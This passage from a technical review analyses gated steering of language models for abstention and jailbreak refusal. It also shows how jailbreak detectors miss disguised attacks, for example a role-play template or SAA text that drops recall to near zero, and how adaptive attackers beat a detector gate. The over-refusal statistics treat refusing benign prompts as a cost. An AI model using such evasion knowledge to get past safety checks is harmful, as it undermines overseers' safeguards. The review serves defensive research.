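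For the same reason, the low rate on number-heavy answers could mean either that the gate has fewer false triggers on arithmetic or that the detector responds weakly to digits and would miss memorised phone numbers and account details. Telling these apart would require running the gate on number-heavy text in which the memorised passages are already known.

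## Gated abstention on unsolvable and unanswerable questions

Language models often make up answers to questions that can't be answered, such as a maths problem that leaves out a number needed to solve it, or a question about an object that isn't in the accompanying photograph. Steering can push them to abstain, which means saying they can't answer. A miss leaves the made-up answer in place, while a false trigger can make the model abstain on a question it would have answered correctly.

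As with refusals, a false trigger does harm only if it makes the outcome worse, and abstaining loses nothing when the model would have answered wrongly. Suppose a gate fires on 10% of answerable questions, the model would have got half of those right, and steering makes it abstain on 80% of that half. Accuracy on answerable questions then falls by only 4 points. With a weak model, a small drop in accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a high false-trigger rate.

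Ungated steering towards abstention isn't selective, even when the vector comes from closely matched questions. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built pairs of questions from shared templates, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote an invented novel. Adding the resulting directions to the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made it abstain more on ambiguous questions and questions about invented things, but also on answerable ones.

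### Knowledge and verbalization in maths problems

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) trained two linear probes on the activations of models working through maths problems. The "knowledge" probe predicts whether the problem is unsolvable, and the "verbalization" probe predicts whether the model's written solution treats it as unsolvable. A larger language model labelled the solutions for the verbalization probe, and its labels closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 100 solutions.

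The name "knowledge probe" is loose, since the probe shows only that the activations contain information about solvability. It can disagree with the verbalization probe. For example, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170 when asked how many license plates have two different letters that must also be the same. The knowledge probe classified the problem as unsolvable, while the verbalization probe predicted that the model would treat it as solvable.

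The problems come from ReliableMath, a benchmark with 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, which its creators made by removing essential information or adding a contradiction. Xiros and colleagues steered the models on 280 problems of each kind. They used the knowledge direction, the verbalization direction or a combination of the two, and let the knowledge probe control the gate at every token:

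$$\mathbf{h}_t' = \mathbf{h}_t + g_t\,m\,\nu\,\mathbf{w}, \qquad g_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p_K(\mathbf{h}_t) > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ is the chosen direction scaled to length one, $\nu$ is the average size of the activations at that layer, and $m$ sets the strength. $p_K$ is the knowledge probe's estimate that the problem is unsolvable.

### Abstention with and without the gate

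Without steering, Qwen3-4B-Instruct abstained on about 1% of the solvable problems (roughly 3 of the 280). At high strengths, always-on steering along the verbalization or combined direction raised this to roughly 60–80% (about 170 to 220 problems), which Xiros and colleagues call "catastrophic for specificity".

They report that gating drastically reduces these false abstentions while keeping many of the correct ones on unsolvable problems, but they plot the gated rates without giving the numbers. They also measured only how often the model abstained, so a problem it would have solved but got wrong because of steering would not count as a loss.

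On the larger Qwen3-30B-Instruct, always-on steering also caused many false abstentions, and gating brought them back to a low level. For unsolvable problems, the combined direction worked best on the 4B model, but the knowledge direction alone worked best on the 30B model at high strengths.

On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B, steering shifted the activations along the probes' directions but had no detectable effect on abstention at any strength, with or without the gate. The evidence for this gate therefore comes from two other models, both in the same family.

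Prompting is a simpler alternative to gated steering. Xiros and colleagues found that telling a model that a problem might be unsolvable increased correct abstentions in every model they tested, including Llama and Gemma, and caused few false abstentions. They did not compare the prompt directly with gated steering, so it is unclear whether steering works better.

### Why a threshold of 0.5 may be too low

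A threshold of 0.5 looks neutral, but 81% of the knowledge probe's training examples came from unsolvable problems. Unless the researchers reweighted the classes, a token that carries no evidence either way would get a probability of about 0.81 and open the gate. Writing $\Lambda$ for how many times likelier the activations are under an unsolvable problem than under a solvable one,

$$\frac{p_K}{1-p_K} = \Lambda \times \frac{0.81}{0.19}, \qquad\text{so } p_K > 0.5 \text{ whenever } \Lambda > 0.23.$$

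The gate would stay closed only if the activations were at least 4.3 times as likely to come from a solvable problem.

The probe's AUROC on Qwen3-4B-Instruct was 0.79. If the scores for both classes followed bell curves of equal width, the gate would open on about 76% of tokens in solvable problems and 97% in unsolvable ones. With reweighted classes, the figures would be about 28% and 72%. Either way, a typical solution to a solvable problem would contain many steered tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a low rate of false abstention.

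One possible explanation is that most of those pushes do nothing, as with the redundant single-token interventions in Zhang and colleagues' memorisation study. Another is that the probe was trained on most of the test problems. The validation data made up about a sixth of the total, or roughly 52 of the 313 solvable problems. If the 280 steered problems were all different, at least 228 of them would have been in the probe's training set. The gate could then have far fewer false triggers in this test than on new problems.

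### Dr. No's graded gate

*Dr. No* presents a steering method for vision-language models with a gate that can open partially. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested it mainly on LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B. From one layer, they selected three SAE features that were more active when the model correctly chose "Unanswerable" and three that were more active when it correctly answered. The steering vector $\mathbf{v}$ adds the directions of the abstention features and subtracts those of the answering features. The method applies $\mathbf{v}$ to every prompt token, including image tokens, but not to the reply.

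The gate's readout $u(x)$ is the average activation of the three abstention features at the last token of the prompt. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function, converts the readout into a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the steering vector:

$$g(x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u(x)-\tau}{T}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the readout at which the gate is half open. The temperature $T$ sets how sharply it opens around that point. Hasanov and colleagues calculate both from the average readouts for unanswerable and answerable calibration questions, $\bar u_a$ and $\bar u_c$:

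$$\tau = \tfrac12(\bar u_a + \bar u_c), \qquad T = \tfrac14(\bar u_a - \bar u_c).$$

If a question has the average unanswerable readout, which is two temperatures above the threshold, it gets $\sigma(2)$, or 88%, of the full steering. A question with the average answerable readout gets $\sigma(-2)$, or 12%. Halving the temperature would change these to 98% and 2%. An optional floor $g_{\min}$ sets a minimum fraction of steering for every question by replacing $g$ with $g_{\min} + (1-g_{\min})g$. With a floor of 0.2, a question with the average answerable readout would get 30% of the full steering.

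Even without a floor, this gate never turns steering off completely, so the false-trigger rate no longer has an exact meaning. Every answerable question gets some steering, in varying amounts, and the effect on benign tasks is the average harm this does. On a multiple-choice test, weak steering changes the answer only when "Unanswerable" was already close to being the model's preferred option.

### Answers lost and abstentions gained

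Hasanov and colleagues tested LLaVA on two benchmarks. UNK-VQA contains answerable and unanswerable questions about images. MM-UPD pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version, in which the correct option is missing, the options don't fit the question, or the image doesn't fit the question. Each cell below gives accuracy on answerable questions, then the rate of correct abstention on unanswerable ones, in percent.

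| Method | UNK-VQA | Missing option | Unrelated options | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 37.5 / 33.2 | 81.1 / 32.3 | 78.8 / 65.3 | 76.3 / 78.1 |
| Abstention prompt | 6.1 / 93.8 | 75.7 / 56.1 | 73.8 / 87.2 | 63.0 / 97.1 |
| Logit bias | 31.2 / 43.3 | 77.9 / 46.3 | 78.6 / 70.9 | 76.1 / 59.3 |
| Dense steering | 33.1 / 45.2 | 80.3 / 36.8 | 75.5 / 73.1 | 75.7 / 79.6 |
| Dr. No, gated | 31.5 / 50.3 | 80.4 / 40.9 | 77.9 / 77.4 | 75.1 / 84.6 |

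On UNK-VQA, Dr. No raised correct abstention by 17.1 points and lowered accuracy by 6.0 points, a loss of about one in six of the answers LLaVA would have got right. The prompt, which told the model not to guess, raised correct abstention by 60.6 points but lost five in six of the right answers. On MM-UPD, where Dr. No used weaker steering at an earlier layer, it lowered accuracy by only about one point.

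How much of this selectivity comes from the gate is unknown. Hasanov and colleagues tried settings with and without the gate and chose a gated setting for each benchmark, but they don't report results for the same features with the gate off. Their ablations change the features and the direction of steering but leave the gate unchanged.

The closest always-on comparison is logit bias, which adds a constant to the score of the abstention option on every question. Dense steering works on the raw activations instead of SAE features, and it is unclear whether it had a gate. At Dr. No's 31.5% accuracy on UNK-VQA, interpolating between the published strengths gives about 42% correct abstention for logit bias and 47% for dense steering, against 50.3% for Dr. No. The logit-bias runs may not be comparable, because on questions with an unrelated image the model abstained less often with logit bias than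 without steering, which a bias towards abstaining should not cause.

Results at different steering strengths suggest that the gate lets through a good deal of steering on answerable questions. When Hasanov and colleagues increased the strength from 1 to 7 on UNK-VQA, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 35.7% to 29.5%, while correct abstention rose from 38.1% to 54.4%. Extra strength would have had little effect on answerable questions if the gate were almost closed on them, so either it let through substantial steering on many of them, or LLaVA's confidence in its answers was so low that weak steering was enough to change them.

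Dr. No's advantage over prompting also depends on the benchmark. The main MM-UPD measure counts a pair as correct only if the model answers the solvable version and abstains on the unsolvable one. Dr. No beat the prompt on unrelated images (57.6% against 52.3%) but lost on missing options (30.2% against 37.7%) and unrelated options (45.5% against 50.5%). These figures, from Hasanov and colleagues' own table, contradict their statement that it improves on the prompt in all three categories. Combining Dr. No with the prompt gave the best average, 49.2%, but on UNK-VQA the combination cut accuracy to 4.0%.

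### When each gate reads the model

Dr. No's gate runs once on the prompt, before generation begins, so it can't respond to a contradiction that emerges during the solution. Hasanov and colleagues attribute Dr. No's weak results on MuSiQue to this, because a model has to combine several facts there before it becomes clear that one is missing. The knowledge probe's gate keeps running during generation and might catch such cases.

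For maths, though, reading the probe early may be enough. In the three reasoning models that Xiros and colleagues tested, the probe could detect unsolvability from the start of the reasoning and improved little afterwards. Reading continually also risks a feedback loop that a gate reading only the prompt avoids. If a false trigger makes the model write that information seems to be missing, those words may raise the probe's score at later tokens and keep the gate open.

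### Confident errors

Both gates read the activations of the model they are meant to correct. If those activations reflect only the model's uncertainty about its answer, the gates will miss questions that the model answers incorrectly with high confidence.

Dr. No seems more exposed to this problem. Hasanov and colleagues selected its abstention features using only unanswerable questions on which the model already abstained. The readout could therefore be measuring how close the model is to abstaining, not whether the question has an answer. The detector was also weakest on questions with a missing option, where the image and question make sense together and the model may have a plausible answer to give. On these questions, Dr. No recovered only 13% of the abstentions that LLaVA had missed, compared with 35% on questions with unrelated options.

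But the gate must sometimes open on questions the model would otherwise answer. Hasanov and colleagues also tested Dr. No on text, using Qwen3.5-2B and three sets of maths problems. The last column of the table below is calculated from the abstention rates.

| Problems | Accuracy on answerable, unsteered / Dr. No | Correct abstention, unsteered / Dr. No | Missed abstentions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
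| MMLU maths | 57.3% / 56.4% | 68.9% / 88.4% | 63% |
| UMWP | 80.9% / 74.3% | 54.2% / 80.2% | 57% |
| GSM8K | 75.7% / 77.0% | 89.9% / 95.9% | 59% |

Dr. No recovered about 60% of the missed abstentions on each set. Hasanov and colleagues note that it gained most where the unsteered model abstained least, and suggest that it mainly corrects overconfidence. But recovering the same share on every set would also produce that pattern, because a model that abstains less has more missed abstentions to recover. The recovered cases could all be ones in which the model was wavering between answering and abstaining, not overconfident.

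Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, directly distinguished uncertain errors from confident ones. They asked three models 4,000 factual questions from PopQA and collected one standard answer and five random samples for each question. When all six answers were wrong, they called the error uncertain if at most two samples repeated the standard answer and confident if at least four did. They then steered the models towards "unknown" on every question, without a gate.

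| Model | Rise in abstention, uncertain errors | Rise in abstention, confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 points | 5 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30 points | 4 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 points | 2 points |

Their probe also flagged uncertain errors 21 to 32 percentage points more often than confident ones, and a gate based on the entropy of the first answer token flagged only 22% to 41% of confident errors. Like the steering, both detectors therefore work less well on confident errors.

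This makes the problem easy to overlook, because retained effect compares gated steering with always-on steering. Llama made 180 uncertain errors and 259 confident ones. Always-on steering turned about 80 of the uncertain errors and 13 of the confident ones into abstentions. A gate that fired on every uncertain error and no confident one would retain 80/93, or 86%, of the effect on these two groups, but would leave all 259 confident errors uncorrected. A perfect gate would turn only 13 more errors into abstentions. At the strength that Sadeghi and Becker used, a better detector would help little unless the vector also converted more of the confident errors.

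PopQA is an imperfect stand-in for unanswerable questions because its questions have answers. Also, depending on the model, 68–92% of the examples used to derive the "unknown" direction were questions on which the model already abstained, so the direction has much the same bias as Dr. No's features. A vector derived from wrong answers alone might do better, but Sadeghi and Becker did not test one.

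The knowledge probe avoids part of this bias because its labels come from the problems, not from the model's answers. There is decent evidence that such a probe can detect flaws that a model fails to act on. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) interrupted reasoning models that had failed to abstain on unsolvable problems and asked why the problem couldn't be solved. The models often explained why correctly. By the end of the reasoning, probes on their activations distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy in most models.

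Liu and colleagues used a probe to decide when to intervene, although they prompted the model to abstain or ended its reasoning early instead of steering it. On one benchmark, correct abstention by a reasoning version of Llama 8B rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, while accuracy on solvable problems fell only from 62.0% to 60.9%. But they found that models were less confident in "I don't know" when they failed to abstain. Many of the problems on which the method led the model to abstain correctly may have been ones where it was uncertain.

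Xiros and colleagues don't report how often their gate fired on problems for which the unsteered model made up an answer, which are the ones where a miss matters. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the correlation between the knowledge and verbalization scores was 0.59 on those problems and 0.68 on problems where the model abstained. The knowledge score therefore doesn't just reflect what the model is about to output, though the two scores are still closely related.

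A probe trained on true labels also works less well on kinds of question it wasn't trained on. *You Only Pass Once* (2026), which combines answering and abstaining in a single pass, reports that trained judgments of answerability pick up features of their source material and become less accurate elsewhere. A probe trained on edited maths problems may therefore be partly detecting the edits rather than whether the problems can be solved.

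## Thresholds on new inputs: jailbreak detectors and a gate that never fired

A probe can lose accuracy on kinds of questions missing from its training data, and a threshold set on one collection of prompts can similarly fail on another. Much of the evidence for this comes from detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

### No false triggers in 100 prompts

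Bosco and Srinivasan report some of the best results for a refusal gate. Besides Falcon-Mamba, they gated two transformers (the standard attention-based design), the recurrent model RWKV-6, and Zamba2, which combines the transformer and recurrent designs. Attack success in the table below is the share of jailbroken harmful prompts that got an unsafe reply. Zamba2 appears twice because they steered it at two places.

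| Model | Attack success, unsteered / gated | Over-refusal added by the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 98.0% / 5.0% | 0.0 points |
| Mistral 7B | 98.0% / 14.0% | 0.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0% / 0.0% | 0.0 points |
| RWKV-6 7B | 47.5% / 27.5% | 0.0 points |
| Zamba2 7B, attention output | 31.7% / 0.0% | 0.0 points |
| Zamba2 7B, Mamba output | 31.7% / 5.0% | 0.0 points |

Always-on steering of Zamba2 led to 99.0% over-refusal, so the gate seems to have prevented all of steering's harm to benign tasks. On Falcon-Mamba, the detector fired on none of the 100 benign prompts. It fired on all 100 harmful prompts in a test where the attacker tuned each prompt against the defence.

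Zero triggers in 100 prompts is compatible with a false-trigger rate above zero. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no triggers in 100 independent prompts is $(1-f)^{100}$. The largest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 3.0\%.$$

A gate with a perfect score on this test could therefore still misfire on 300 of every 10,000 benign prompts. This upper limit is approximately $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts tested. Ruling out a false-trigger rate above 1% takes about 300 benign prompts without a trigger, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000. The same limit applies to the 100 harmful prompts, so the true miss rate could be as high as 3%. Bosco and Srinivasan give a sample size of only 40 for RWKV-6. If that was also the number of benign prompts, the limit is about 7%.

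Zero added over-refusal is weaker evidence still, since some false triggers don't change whether the model refuses.

The bigger problem is that the calculation assumes these benign prompts are a random sample of those the gate will receive, but they resembled the detector's training data. When Bosco and Srinivasan wrapped benign prompts in jailbreak-style templates, the detector at Zamba2's Mamba output fired on 100% of them. Adding such prompts to the training data, which had worked for Falcon-Mamba, fixed the problem at Zamba2's attention output but not at its Mamba output. They conclude that the last row of the table has no deployable trigger, even though its added over-refusal is 0.0.

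Recall can also collapse completely. One widely known role-play template lowered the RWKV-6 detector's firing rate on harmful prompts from 100% to 0%. A confidence interval from the original test could not have predicted this drop, because it accounts only for random variation among prompts of the same kind.

### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how well thresholds carry over for four detectors that use a model's internal signals:

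- **MTK** ranks 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half harmful, by how close their activations are to the new prompt's at each layer. It flags prompts whose pattern of ranks is unusual for a benign prompt.
- **GradSafe** compares the gradients a prompt produces with those from known safe and unsafe prompts.
- **HiddenDetect** looks for signs of refusal in the model's activations.
- **A linear probe**, which they trained on MTK's reference prompts, separates harmful from benign activations.

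They also tested a simple text filter that flags passages with high perplexity. The four chat models have 7 or 8 billion parameters each and date from 2023 and 2024.

To limit the false-positive rate to $\alpha$, they set the threshold at the score that a fraction $\alpha$ of the benign calibration prompts exceeded. Their curated prompts came from Dolly, a set of instructions written for training chatbots. They then tested the thresholds on ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of prompts from real users. The next table shows the share of benign ToxicChat prompts that each detector flagged at a threshold meant to flag 5%.

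| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Only one of the 20 combinations stayed within the 5% budget. Some deviation is expected because only ten of the 200 calibration prompts scored above the threshold, but Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that chance alone would rarely push the rate above 9%. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations also exceeded 5%. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak attempt made little difference, so a few mislabelled attacks don't explain the excess.

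Calibrating on prompts from real users helped, whereas a larger calibration set would not have solved the problem. MTK had a lower false-positive rate when calibrated on an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts than with the Dolly threshold. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still imperfectly.

MTK and the probe exceeded the budget partly because their benign reference prompts include other prompts from Dolly. Dolly prompts therefore score as especially benign, which makes the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. The perplexity filter has no reference prompts, yet it exceeded the budget on all four models. This is more likely because real users' messages contain typos, fragments and pasted material that a curated collection lacks.

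### What recalibration costs

Recalibrating on ToxicChat brought the false-positive rate close to 5% but lowered recall. On Llama 2, MTK's average recall over twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, and the linear probe's fell from 95.4% to 70.5%. On Mistral, GradSafe's fell from 75.4% to 35.0%. Much of the original recall had therefore depended on thresholds that flagged far more benign prompts than intended.

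HiddenDetect on Mistral is the exception. Its Dolly threshold had been too high, and recalibration raised its average recall from 3.7% to 9.4%. Thresholds can drift in either direction, but upward drift is easier to miss because benign users don't complain about it.

Five false triggers per 100 benign prompts may still be too many for a chatbot, so Tehabsim and colleagues also set a limit of 1%. The table compares some of the stronger combinations, with all thresholds set on ToxicChat.

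| Detector and model | Mean AUROC | Mean recall, 5% budget | Mean recall, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, Llama 3 | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe, Llama 2 | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Linear probe, Llama 3 | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| GradSafe, Llama 2 | 0.937 | 69.7% | 22.0% |
| HiddenDetect, Vicuna | 0.930 | 52.9% | 26.8% |
| MTK, Vicuna | 0.912 | 55.4% | 36.9% |

No internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average with the 1% budget. A high AUROC also didn't make a detector suitable for a strict gate. MTK on Llama 3 has the highest AUROC and the highest recall with the 5% budget, but it has the lowest recall in the table with the 1% budget, where the linear probe on the same model catches more than twice as many attacks.

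The results at the 1% false-positive budget are less precise than the others. Each test set had 500 benign prompts, so the budget allows five false positives, but the internal detectors produced between two and ten. MTK on Vicuna produced ten, twice the budget, so some of its recall comes from a looser threshold.

### Why a high AUROC is not enough

The shape of the ROC curve determines how far AUROC can mislead. If $r(f)$ is the recall at false-positive rate $f$, then

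$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 r(f)\,df.$$

A gate with a 5% budget uses only the leftmost twentieth of this curve. Suppose recall is $r_0$ at a false-positive rate of $f_0$. To the left of $f_0$ recall can be no higher than $r_0$, and to the right it can be no higher than 1, so

$$\text{AUROC} \le r_0 f_0 + (1-f_0) = 1 - f_0(1-r_0).$$

A detector that catches no attacks within a 5% false-positive budget can still have an AUROC as high as 0.95, or 0.99 with a 1% budget. AUROC reaches these maximums when every attack scores just below the threshold.

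Something close to this happened with MTK on Llama 2. Its AUROC on one family of attacks, SAA, was 0.942. If the scores of attacks and benign prompts had followed bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would imply a recall of about 72% at a 5% false-positive rate. With the threshold set to target that rate, the actual recall was 11.4% and the actual false-positive rate was 5.4%. A looser threshold raised recall to 100% and the false-positive rate to 7.6%, which is 11 more false positives among the 500 benign test prompts.

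Loosening the threshold slightly isn't a reliable fix, because the right adjustment differs between attacks and models, and nobody knows in advance where the scores of a new attack will cluster. It also wouldn't help where the ranking is wrong. HiddenDetect on Llama 3 had an AUROC of 0.090 for SAA, which means it usually scored these attacks below benign prompts, so catching them would require flagging most benign prompts as well.

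Which prompts a gate misses matters as much as how many. Tehabsim and colleagues added SAA's text to 850 different harmful requests, and MTK caught 11.2% of the resulting prompts on Llama 2 and 0.7% on Llama 3. Without that text, it caught 93.5% and 96.9%. A gate based on this detector would therefore miss mainly the disguised requests, where steering can help most. The same may have happened with the WildGuard gate on Phi-3 Mini.

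The study tested the detectors without any steering behind them, and a missed attack doesn't always produce a harmful reply. Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 replies that an automated judge had marked as harmful and found actionable harm in only three. However, the attackers in the study did not adapt to the detectors. In one of Bosco and Srinivasan's tests, attackers who optimised prompts against a complete gated system raised attack success from 3.7% to 15.3%. Optimising against always-on steering failed, so the weak point was the detector.

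### Changing the reference prompts

A detector's recall can vary even at a fixed budget, because its scores also depend on its reference prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues drew new reference prompts for MTK on Mistral and changed nothing else, its recall on SAA ranged from 0% to 100%.

They also tried to repair the weakness by replacing 200 of the 1,600 reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA attacks, then resetting the threshold for a 5% budget. The change was worthwhile on Llama 3, where recall on SAA rose from 0.2% to 100% while average recall on the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, it lowered recall on SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and on the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. Anyone who updates a gate after finding a miss should therefore retest it on the attacks it used to catch.

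The released version of MTK also appears to use a lucky random seed. Out of about 50 seeds, the default ranked first by average AUROC on three of the four models and second on the other. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why. Results from a single published configuration can clearly overstate how well a rebuilt detector would perform.

### Setting the budget first in REACT

Instead of maximising F1, as Lee and colleagues did for CAST, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *REACT*, set a limit on false triggers first. They steer reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, by adding a vector to the activations once, at the third token of that chain. Their gate reads the activations $\mathbf{h}$ at the same token just before the edit:

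$$s(\mathbf{h}) = (\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{c})^\top\mathbf{w}, \qquad g = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s(\mathbf{h}) \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ points from the average activations for benign requests to the average for harmful ones, and $\mathbf{c}$ is the centre of the training data. To choose the threshold $\tau$, the researchers discard every value that would flag more than 5% of benign requests in a development set. From the remaining values, they pick the one with the highest recall and break ties by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of benign requests not flagged. Because the rule doesn't use precision, the share of harmful requests in the development set doesn't affect the threshold.

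The development set contained 90 benign requests, so the 5% limit allowed at most four false triggers. By the same reasoning as for zero in 100, four false triggers in 90 requests are compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. A 1% limit would have allowed none, and 90 requests would have been too few to confirm that the true rate was 1% or less.

The test results for an 8-billion-parameter model are nonetheless excellent. In the results below, a response counts as safe only if a safety classifier approves both the chain of thought and the answer. The harmful requests come from StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench, and the figures are averages over three runs.

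| Measure | Unsteered | Always-on | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, safe responses | 29.06% | 82.05% | 82.05% |
| SORRY-Bench, safe responses | 47.48% | 75.11% | 74.96% |
| Benign requests refused | 5.33% | 10.67% | 5.40% |
| Usefulness on benign requests (0–100) | 91.96 | 87.35 | 91.86 |
| Benign requests steered | 0% | 100% | 4.67% |

On StrongREJECT, the gated model's outputs matched the always-on model's token for token, so it retained the full steering effect. On SORRY-Bench, it retained over 99% of the effect. The gate stayed within the false-trigger budget, firing 70 times in 1,500 benign responses.

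With those 70 triggers, the gated model refused only one more request than the unsteered model in 1,500 responses. Always-on steering raised the refusal rate by just 5.3 points, so the 70 triggers would have added only about four refusals even if steering had had its average effect on those responses. REACT can tolerate a 5% false-trigger rate because a false trigger rarely leads to a refusal. With CAST's refusal vector, always-on steering made Qwen 1.5 1.8B refuse 96% of harmless prompts, so a 5% false-trigger rate would have added almost 5 points of over-refusal. The acceptable false-trigger rate therefore depends on how much harm each false trigger does.

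REACT's threshold probably held up because the test was easy for the detector. The 500 benign requests were short, general instructions from Alpaca, and the harmful sets appear to consist of plain requests, without the disguises that defeated MTK. Varying the false-trigger limit between 1% and 10% changed the results little, which suggests that the detector separated the two kinds of request by a wide margin. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues warn that the gate may shift with a different domain or population. The ToxicChat results suggest that REACT's false-trigger rate could be several times higher with real users.

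A gate that never fires meets any limit on false triggers, so the limit needs to be paired with a minimum recall, say 60%. That would rule out such a gate during calibration, but the recall also has to hold on new inputs.

### A gate that never fired on its targets

In *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), Xun describes a gate that passed calibration and then missed every target. Xun preregistered the experiment, fixing the thresholds, test sets, success criteria and wording of the possible conclusions before collecting the data.

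The model is a tiny transformer with 25.7 million parameters. Each prompt presents observations from a made-up world and asks what would happen to one variable if someone set another to a given value. In confounded worlds, the correlation between the two variables is misleading about the causal effect and may even have the opposite sign. The model tends to follow the correlation in these worlds, although a linear probe can find the causal structure in its activations. Steering was supposed to make the model give the causal answer in confounded worlds, the target inputs, without affecting its answers in other worlds.

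The detector compresses the activations to eight numbers and applies a simple linear classifier. Xun trained it with three random seeds on 40 calibration worlds, only nine of which were positive examples. On the validation worlds, it never fired on a benign input and caught half of the targets. (The abstract says instead that the detector fired on none of the out-of-distribution calibration worlds, which are the targets. That can't be right if recall was 0.5, as the results section states.)

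Those validation figures come from only eight worlds. Even if all eight were benign, zero triggers would be compatible with a false-trigger rate of 31%. There were nine positive examples in 40 worlds, so the validation set probably contained about two, and a recall of one half may mean that the detector caught one of them.

The next table gives the results on new worlds. Xun fits a straight line to the model's answers against the true causal effects, and the "pull" is the constant error that remains. An ideal model would have a pull of zero.

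| Measure | Criterion fixed in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benign generations that triggered the gate | at most 2% | 6.9%, 6.9% and 7.3% |
| Target generations that triggered the gate | none set | 0 of 2,400 |
| Pull towards the correlational answer | at most 0.08 | 0.382 |
| Wrong sign when the true effect is negative | at most 14 of 27 worlds | 25 of 27 |
| Worsening on benign worlds | at most 0.05 | about 0.004 |

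The gate wrongly fired on 44, 44 and 47 of the 640 benign generations, depending on the seed, and never fired on the target worlds, where steering was needed. The gated model therefore behaved exactly like the unsteered one on those worlds and retained none of the steering effect.

The sample is smaller than 2,400 suggests. The counts fit 50 target worlds with 16 generations each, scored by three detectors. If generations from the same world tend to get similar scores, the effective sample is closer to 50, and the true share of target worlds that trigger the gate could be almost 6%. The 44 false triggers could also all have come from three of the 40 benign worlds. Neither correction would make the gate work, but the percentages are less precise than they look.

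Xun calls the result a "complete inversion" and argues that the detector learned to recognise what the calibration targets looked like, not which inputs needed steering. This may well be right, since a more flexible probe from earlier in the project separated families of worlds with an AUROC of 0.962, but scored only 0.366, worse than chance, on the hardest family when Xun left it out of training. However, the trigger counts don't establish that the final detector ranked benign worlds above targets. By the bound derived above, zero recall at a false-trigger rate of 7% is compatible with an AUROC of 0.93. The targets might have scored just below the threshold, as with MTK on Llama 2. Lowering the threshold would help in that case but would be useless if the ranking were reversed. Distinguishing the two cases would require the detector's raw scores.

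### Steering without the gate

A better detector would not have been enough. Xun removed the gate, computed a separate steering vector for each prompt, and steered every input at two strengths.

| Steering strength | Pull towards the correlational answer | Slope (ideal 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.382 | 0.824 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.677 |
| 1.0 | 0.264 | 0.572 |

The target for the pull was 0.08, so full-strength steering covered only about 39% of the distance. Steering also weakened the model's response to the true effect, as the falling slope shows. The number of negative-effect worlds with the wrong sign fell only from 25 to 21. A single fixed vector for all prompts gave almost the same results as a separate vector for each.

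A perfect gate at this steering strength could have done no better than 0.264 on the target worlds. It would have been of little use on the benign worlds, since always-on steering did not harm them by Xun's measure.

The steering location doesn't seem to be the cause of the failure. In 48 worlds that met Xun's conditions, replacing the activations at the best location with those from a version of the prompt where the model behaved correctly produced 89% of the wanted change on average. But a deployed system couldn't do this, because it wouldn't have the activations from the corrected version.

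Xun concludes that no linear steering vector at this location can reach the target. Testing two strengths and two ways of building the vector is not enough to support that conclusion, although the falling slope makes it doubtful that pushing harder would help. The experiment used one very small model on a synthetic task, with worlds deliberately different from the calibration set, so its failure rates can't be used to estimate how often gates fail in large chatbots. It does show that a gate can pass calibration and leave benign behaviour intact, yet have no effect on its targets.

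### Logs that expose a silent gate

In the first entry of the project's log, Xun mistakenly blamed the steering for the result, describing it as disturbing the model without any benefit. Records of individual generations later showed that the model had not been steered on the target worlds, so the wrong signs were its own errors.

Xun had planned a statistical test comparing which answers were right before and after gated steering, but no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so the test had nothing to compare. Exact agreement with the unsteered model is desirable on benign inputs, but on inputs that should be steered, it suggests that the gate isn't firing.

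A log that could settle the matter directly would record, for every input:

- the detector's raw score and the threshold in force, which show whether missed targets fall just short or score like ordinary benign inputs
- whether the gate fired and, if it decides at every token, how many tokens it steered
- where the input came from and, in tests, whether it was a target

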